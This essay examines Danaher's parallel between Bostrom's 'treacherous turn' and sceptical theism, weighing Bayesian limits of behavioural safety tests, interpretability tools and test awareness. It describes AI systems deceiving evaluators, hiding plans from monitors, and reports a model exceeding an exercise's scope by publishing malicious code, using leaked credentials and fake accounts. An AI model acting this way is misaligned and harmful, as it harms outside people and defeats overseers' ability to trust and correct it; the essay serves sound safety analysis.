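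Sceptical theists reject that last step. They say that people know little about reality and morality, and have no good reason to think that the goods and evils they know of represent all there are. A greater good might require the deer's suffering in a way that only God understands. Law (2015) summarises the position in *The Pandora's Box Objection to Skeptical Theism*, saying that our cognitive limits make it unsurprising if God has reasons we cannot think of.

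Critics reply that this doubt extends too far. Suppose someone walking in the woods finds a small child tied to a tree, bleeding and in agony. Almost everyone would say the walker should free the child and call an ambulance. But a sceptical theist must allow that the suffering may serve some greater good, in which case stopping it would be a mistake. The philosopher Scott Sehon concludes that sceptical theists should have no confidence in their own moral judgements. Robert Lovering goes further, arguing that sceptical theism undermines every argument for God's existence, since all of them rely on some claim about what God would do. These critics hope that such consequences will persuade sceptical theists to give up their view.

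Danaher takes no side in this dispute, which remains unresolved. Hendricks argues in *Skeptical Theism Unscathed* that objections of this kind have a very limited scope and depend on which theory of knowledge one accepts. The problems that Danaher takes as his model are therefore contested even in theology.

### The parallel with Bostrom

Danaher finds the same pattern of argument in Bostrom. Theists and Bostrom both hold an important belief about a mind far superior to ours. Critics of theism infer that apparently pointless suffering is really pointless, and critics of Bostrom infer that an apparently benevolent machine is really benevolent. Theists and Bostrom reply that these inferences fail because a superior mind may have long-term purposes that people can't detect.

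Danaher admits several differences. God has the greatest possible intelligence and power, whereas a superintelligence would merely have far more than people. Theists believe that God created the universe, so everything in it is some evidence of what God is like, which is not true of a machine. Sceptical theists reject an inference from apparent evil, whereas Bostrom rejects one from apparent good. In a later summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher adds that God is by definition benevolent, while a superintelligence could be malevolent or, more likely, indifferent to people.

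The most important difference is that Bostrom appeals to a motive for deception, while sceptical theists appeal to ignorance. They say the goods we know about may be an unrepresentative sample, but not because anyone has tampered with it. In Bostrom's argument, the machine in the box controls much of what its testers see and gains by misleading them. It is ordinary to distrust evidence from someone with a motive to mislead. An employer knows that job applicants are on their best behaviour at an interview and discounts their charm, without becoming sceptical of people in general.

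A closer religious parallel is Erik Wielenberg's argument about divine lies, which Danaher cites. If God may have reasons beyond our understanding, those might include reasons to deceive us, and then it is hard to see why we should trust scripture. In *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, Wielenberg (2025) now blames this problem on the vast amount of inscrutable evil and God's "track record of deception", rather than on sceptical theism. If a record of deceit is a better reason for distrust than mere superiority, then how much we suspect an AI should depend partly on what similar systems have done.

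### How strongly Bostrom means it

Sceptical theists want to block the inference from apparent evil completely. Bostrom could make a weaker claim, that tests of a very clever machine need careful interpretation. Danaher concedes that some amount of evidence might satisfy Bostrom, but gives four reasons for thinking he intends something stronger. Bostrom raises the treacherous turn against several proposals for controlling an AI. He doubts that every serious project would take the danger into account. He describes many forms of deception, some of which involve plans too long-term for people to follow. He also thinks an existential risk deserves serious attention even when its probability is low, because so much is at stake.

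These reasons show that Bostrom considers the problem important and difficult, but not that he thinks good behaviour is worthless as evidence. A project may overlook a danger that it could have tested for, and a long list of possible tricks makes testing harder without making it useless. The appeal to high stakes also counts against Danaher's reading. Danaher explains in a note that an infinitesimal probability of catastrophe would not be enough to justify concern, but that 0.05 or 0.1 might be. If so, evidence that reduced the probability from 0.05 to almost nothing would remove that justification.

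The passages about playing dumb support Danaher better. Bostrom imagines that programmers secretly monitor a machine's source code and the workings of its mind, and that the machine suspects this and adjusts its thinking. He allows that there may be a brief moment, the "conception of deception", when the machine has realised it needs to deceive people but has not yet hidden that realisation. But he suggests it might then quickly disguise its plotting as some innocuous process. On this account, looking inside the machine may be no more reliable than watching what it does.

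Danaher concludes that people would have to be deeply, perhaps paralysingly, suspicious in all their dealings with AI. He gives the example that, for all anyone knew, Google's self-driving car or IBM's question-answering system Watson had already become intelligent enough to deceive people and was biding its time. He soon conceded to a critic, Kaj Sotala, that this example went too far, but still held that people would not know what warning signs to look for.

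### Absurd distrust or a halt to research

Danaher derives two opposite arguments from this suspicion. One is a *reductio*, which rejects an idea because it has absurd consequences:

(1) If an idea commits us to absurd beliefs, we ought to abandon or revise it.

(2) Bostrom's concept of the treacherous turn commits us to absurd beliefs.

(3) Therefore, we ought to abandon or revise Bostrom's concept of the treacherous turn.

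Danaher supports the second premise by pointing out that engineers constantly rely on past performance when they judge AI systems. This has worked reasonably well, so it seems absurd to stop. He also compares Bostrom to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that we cannot infer from past sunrises alone that the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume had a point, but people rightly ignore it in everyday life, and perhaps they should ignore Bostrom's version too. Danaher's modest conclusion is that deceptive AI could still be a real danger, but people should not dismiss safety tests merely by mentioning the treacherous turn.

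The comparison with Hume is the weaker support for Danaher's objection. Hume's doubt applies equally to every prediction and gives no particular reason to doubt that the sun will rise. Bostrom gives a specific reason why a machine's past conduct might mislead us, which is that the machine could gain from deceiving us. We would take that reason seriously if we were judging a person. The appeal to engineering experience is stronger, but nearly all the experience available in 2015 came from systems that could not have planned a deception. Bostrom uses his story about cars and drones to try to explain why that experience might not apply to systems that could.

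Danaher's other argument is an *a fortiori* ("all the more so") argument. We are used to thinking about what beings like ourselves could bring about, so Bostrom's scenarios look outlandish to us. We have no real idea how a superintelligence would reason, or how likely it would be to try the strange things Bostrom imagines. If Bostrom is right to take these scenarios seriously, we should worry even more than he does. Danaher says that we should then be "shutting down all existing artificial intelligence research and development projects" and hoping that no machine has already made the treacherous turn.

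One could reply that AI also promises great benefits. Danaher answers that people can recognise short-term benefits by experiencing them, but could not know whether a machine that helped them now would be good for them in the long run. He thinks this uncertainty might be the most serious implication of the treacherous turn.

But the same ignorance makes it harder to justify a halt. If we can't judge the long-term effects of building AI, it isn't clear how we can judge those of giving it up, which might include diseases going uncured. The sceptical theist in the woods faces the same problem, since either freeing the child or leaving it there could turn out to be a terrible mistake. Someone who favours a halt can reply that extinction is irreversible, whereas people could resume research later. That is a good reason for caution, but it relies on some judgement of how probable extinction is,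 which we can't derive from ignorance alone.

Danaher thinks one difference from theism favours the *a fortiori* argument. If God made and sustains everything, all our experience is evidence about God's intentions, and it would be absurd to disregard all of it. We would have much less evidence about a superintelligence, most of it from an artificial test environment, so it is more reasonable to doubt what we infer. He is right about the amount of evidence, but he leaves out how people get it. Developers can copy a machine, run it thousands of times under different conditions and examine its workings, which theologians cannot do with God.

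### How probable is probable enough?

Danaher endorses neither argument. The *reductio* appeals to common sense, and the *a fortiori* argument makes plausible claims about how to reason about a mind unlike ours. He thinks the choice between them depends on the modal standard, or how probable a scenario must be to be taken seriously, which he had already left open on his blog. When he presents the *reductio*, he complains of an "absurdly low modal standard" in the debate about AI risk, but he then allows that a low standard might be appropriate for a superintelligence. He leaves the question to the participants in the debate.

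It may not have a single answer, because the probability that justifies a precaution depends on what the precaution costs and how well it works. Let *p* be the probability that a machine will take a treacherous turn, *L* the loss if it does, *r* the share of the risk that a precaution would remove, and *C* the cost of the precaution. On a simple reckoning of expected costs and benefits, the precaution is worth taking when

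$$p\,r\,L > C.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the loss is 1,000 units. Another month of testing that costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.01. A halt to all research that costs 200 units and removes the whole risk is worthwhile only when *p* is above 0.2. At a probability of 0.05, a figure from Danaher's note, the developers should go on testing but need not stop their research. The example illustrates a position between Danaher's two arguments, in which people take the treacherous turn seriously without treating every AI project as intolerable.

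The strong reading of Bostrom rules out this middle position by changing *r*. If every dangerous machine would pass every test, testing removes none of the risk, and no value of *p* makes it worthwhile. Of the two precautions, only a halt would then do any good. But the case for going straight to a halt is much weaker if tests catch even a modest share of dangerous machines.

The formula also shows why some people accept a very low standard. If *L* includes everything humanity might achieve over millions of years, even a tiny probability can justify enormous sacrifices. Danaher rules this out by saying that infinitesimal risks do not count, but he does not defend that limit.

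Danaher returned to improbable catastrophes in 2023, in work with Henrik Skaug Sætra on short-term and long-term AI risks. They recommended treating these risks as organisations already treat others, by estimating how likely and how harmful each one is and matching the response to both. In a tentative illustration, they classed human extinction caused by runaway AI as unlikely but extremely harmful. They warned against both overlooking real dangers and inventing imaginary ones, and said that a company might acknowledge the risk of extinction but tolerate it for now. Their approach gives less probable dangers less weight, so it does not need a fixed modal standard. However, it relies on estimates of probability, and they did not discuss how to make one for a machine that might be faking its test results.

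## What evidence could show that an AI is safe

Kaj Sotala rejected Danaher's example of IBM's Watson, arguing that people know enough about how existing systems work to be fairly confident that none of them has started to plan a deception. Danaher conceded this about existing systems in his May 2015 summary for IEET, but not about future ones. He thought a project seriously trying to build a superintelligence could too easily produce a treacherous one without noticing, because people would not know what to look for.

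Sotala's reply relies on knowledge of how an AI was built, rather than on the good behavior observed in the safety test. People could conclude that Watson was not plotting without watching it behave well for years, because its engineers knew how they had built it. If such knowledge can count as evidence, the treacherous turn does not make every observation worthless, and we can ask how much weight each kind of observation deserves.

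### A ceiling on behavioural tests

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before any testing an AI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe, a 30 per cent chance of being openly unsafe and a 10 per cent chance of being strategically unsafe. An openly unsafe machine hides nothing and passes each test half the time, independently of the others. A strategically unsafe machine knows what the testers want to see and always passes. So does a safe one. After *n* passes in a row, the chance that the machine is safe is

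$$P(\text{safe}\mid n\text{ passes})=\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.1+0.3\times 0.5^{n}}.$$

One pass raises the probability that the machine is safe from 60 to 71 per cent, three passes to 81 and ten to about 86. A thousand further passes would add less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the probability can never exceed 0.6/0.7. The tests are still useful, since they reduce the chance that the machine is unsafe from 40 per cent to 14. But nearly all of that 14 per cent is the chance that it is strategically unsafe, which has risen from 10 per cent because such a machine would pass every test.

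We can now add a different kind of inspection, which safe machines pass 90 per cent of the time and strategically unsafe ones only 20 per cent. A machine that has passed its ten tests and then passes the inspection has about a 96 per cent chance of being safe, which is higher than any number of extra behavioural tests could make it. If it fails the inspection, the chance drops to about 43 per cent.

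The ceiling also depends on an unsafe machine pretending perfectly. If a strategically unsafe machine failed one test in twenty, independently each time, fifty passes would raise the chance of safety to almost 99 per cent. Developers can't count on reaching that figure, because a cleverer machine would presumably fail less often and fifty similar tests might all miss the same weakness. But Danaher's strongest claim, that no amount of good behaviour should reassure us, holds only if the machine never fails a test.

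### A doubt with a cause

Bostrom's doubt is much narrower than Hume's, which would undermine every number in the calculation, including the pass rates for the inspection. Bostrom's changes only the rate at which unsafe machines pass behavioural tests, because some of them have a motive to appear safe.

If the reason for doubting the evidence is that an AI may have a motive to appear safe, the doubt applies only to evidence the AI can influence. An auditor who distrusts a company's own accounts can still check with its bank. An AI may choose its answers in a test, but it cannot choose how much computing power its developers used to train it or change the records of what earlier, simpler versions did.

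Danaher's best rejoinder is that Bostrom imagines the AI hiding its plans in a covert internal process as well as deceiving people through its behaviour. This would make strategically unsafe machines more likely to pass an inspection. If they passed 60 per cent of the time instead of 20, passing would raise the chance that a machine is safe only to 90 per cent. If they passed as often as safe machines do, that chance would stay at 86 per cent.

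The rejoinder succeeds against anyone who thinks that looking inside a machine settles whether it is safe. But it doesn't restore Hume's general doubt, because a machine could do what Bostrom describes only if it had enough control over its own workings to make people's instruments give misleading readings. The extent of that control and the quality of the instruments are empirical questions.

### Safe because it is not yet able

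Sotala's confidence is harder to justify for the systems of 2026. Engineers wrote much of an older program like Watson by hand, whereas a modern language model acquires its abilities in training. *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 introduction to extinction risk, describes such systems as "grown" and says that engineers cannot explain why a modern AI makes a given choice. Developers can still base a safety argument on what a machine cannot do. If it could not carry out a treacherous turn successfully, it poses little immediate danger of one, whatever its goals.

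Outside reviewers have relied heavily on this argument. In *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed with the AI company Anthropic that two of its Claude language models posed a low risk of sabotage, citing experience with earlier models and the two models' limited capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed newer models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report.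 Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but removed nothing from it.

This verdict supports Sotala's view of present AI and Danaher's view of future AI. METR could call the risk low without trusting the models' good conduct, which Danaher had found hard to imagine. But an argument based on what models cannot do no longer works once they become capable of it, and METR did not think the evidence needed to replace that argument was good enough.

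The argument also depends on measuring capabilities correctly, which a machine could prevent by pretending to be less capable than it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore separately argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include that the models might have more of these capabilities than the company believes, and that capabilities and dispositions might change suddenly as models grow. To argue that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, Anthropic appeals to its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed adversarially, the way it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment assessment. Some of this evidence does not come from testing the current model's behavior, so it is the right kind of evidence for overcoming the limit on what such tests can show, although METR found the case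 as a whole too weak.

### Misconduct that the tests missed

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, 15 outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

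Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned, citing recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It found no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. The incidents are therefore a poor fit for the treacherous turn, since no model had been waiting for a chance to misbehave. Yet Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

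This shows that the Bayesian example was generous to assume that openly unsafe machines fail each test half the time, which lets ten tests catch almost all of them. If instead a sixth of them, or 5 per cent of all machines, misbehave only in a situation that no test includes, the ceiling falls from 86 to 80 per cent, even though no more machines are deceptive. Repeating the old tests will not help, but one well-chosen new test might, and Anthropic has since added exercises that target these behaviours. Engineers learn from car and aircraft accidents in the same way, but they may not be able to do so with a superintelligence if the first accident is the catastrophe.

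Anthropic's finding of no concealment does not cover a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Bostrom's machine goes further than deceiving an outsider to complete a task, because it deceives its own developers about its goals, but a model that uses fake accounts this way already has some of the skills involved.

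### Knowing that it is a test

A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that such recognition might have weakened the evidence for that model's alignment. The AISI incident led to a similar disagreement. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed over why newer models behaved better. Training might have improved the models, or they might have been more aware that they were being evaluated. Both explanations predict good scores, so more scores of the same kind can't show which is right.

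Experiments that change what the model believes about its situation can provide better evidence. In its September assessment, Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident, by itself, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be real. The model could read the evidence correctly, but during the incident it clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

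Anthropic then rewound the record to just before the model committed to publishing the package, and edited the evidence it saw. Signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. The model stopped uploading the package by the original route only when it was told bluntly that the machine it was contacting was live on the public internet.

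Mythos 5 behaved badly while telling itself that it was in a test, so it was not behaving well for an audience. Moderate evidence that it was not in a test changed what it said much more than what it did. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept referring to a simulation. By September, it regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

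The newer models are harder to judge. When Anthropic recreated the exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The 30 per cent figure may therefore overstate how often they would act this way in the real world, and Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions from it in either direction.

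These experiments also partly answer Danaher's complaint that nobody would know what to look for. One possible sign is that a model admits more to one audience than to another. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27 per cent when the question came as a private note that its operators would supposedly not read. Another possible sign is GLM-5.3's unprompted reasoning about its own training. But researchers noticed both signs in systems that did little to hide them, and Danaher was worried about a machine that would hide them well.

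### Reading internal states

Inspecting a model's internal workings should be harder to fool than conversation, and researchers have made some progress. MINT's *Alignment and Control* (2026), a research newsletter, describes "activation oracles", developed by Adam Karvonen, Samuel Marks and nine co-authors. They trained a language model to read another model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state as it processes text, and to answer questions about them in ordinary language. In one test, the oracle recovered 21 per cent of the words that the examined model was concealing, compared with 4 per cent for the best existing interpretability method.

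That is a fivefold improvement, but still far below the 80 per cent of strategically unsafe machines that the inspection caught in the Bayesian example. If an inspection caught only 21 per cent of them and still passed 90 per cent of safe machines, a pass would raise the probability that a machine is safe from 86 to only 87 per cent. The comparison is loose because finding a secret word is different from finding a secret plan, but nothing suggests that plans would be easier to find.

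MINT reports that Raffaello Fornasiere and four colleagues found in August 2026 that the oracles also do significantly worse without a safe base model to train on. Developers who want to know whether a model is safe may not have a related one they already trust.

Anthropic used two other tools on Mythos 5. One generates a paragraph describing what a set of activations seems to represent, but the description can include fabricated details. The other scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word, but it can only score single words. Anthropic treats agreement between them as meaningful evidence. The tools gave weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Anthropic still trusts the model's written reasoning and answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is sensible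 for now, but an AI with a motive to look good could shape its words more easily than any other evidence about it.

MIRI adds a reason for pessimism that does not require the machine to plan anything. If developers use an instrument during training to reject models with dangerous-looking thoughts, they may drive such thoughts "underground", where the instrument can no longer detect them. The instrument would remove the models whose dangerous thoughts it detects, so some that it cannot read would survive. This makes Bostrom's covert process more plausible than his own story does, because the AI does not have to realise that it should hide. It also gives developers a reason to keep some inspections out of training, so that passing them is still evidence of safety.

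### Can predictions of catastrophe be wrong?

Danaher's worry that no evidence could rule out a later turn resembles a common complaint that predictions of AI catastrophe can't be falsified. Bad behaviour by a model is taken to confirm the danger, but good behaviour doesn't count against it because the model may be pretending. MIRI looks vulnerable to this complaint. Its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively. MIRI cites experiments in which models deceived their evaluators as early signs of trouble, but also warns that an AI can be docile when convenient "without actually being docile".

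Someone who reasons consistently with probabilities must count a good result as evidence of safety if they would count a bad result as evidence of danger, because their present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold afterwards. In the Bayesian example, a machine that has passed its ten tests has an 80 per cent chance of passing the inspection. Passing would put the chance of safety at 96 per cent and failing would put it at 43, and the weighted average is 86, the same as before the inspection. The two shifts can differ in size. If MIRI thinks that testers would rarely catch a deceptive model, it can treat a model caught deceiving them as strong evidence of danger and a clean record as weak evidence of safety, but it cannot treat a clean record as no evidence.

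The complaint that the argument can't be tested applies more to its final prediction than to the claims behind it. Only building a superintelligence and surviving it would refute the claim that it will kill everyone, and even survival would be weak evidence at first if the machine might be waiting to act. But the prediction relies on claims that people can test earlier, such as that training often produces goals the developers did not intend, or that models act to protect those goals from correction. A forecaster who said in advance which results would lower their estimate of the risk, and by how much, would answer most of the complaint.

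In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims that their models are safe are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. No settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra wants outside investigators to spend less effort checking such claims and more producing evidence, by framing specific hypotheses, testing them in many ways and publishing as much of the data as they can.

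Such work could estimate how often a deceptive machine would pass an inspection, which was an invented number in the Bayesian example. Researchers can train models to keep known secrets and count how many an inspection uncovers, as in the secret-word test. The result would hold for machines that hide things about as well as the trained models do, but a superintelligence might be much better at it.
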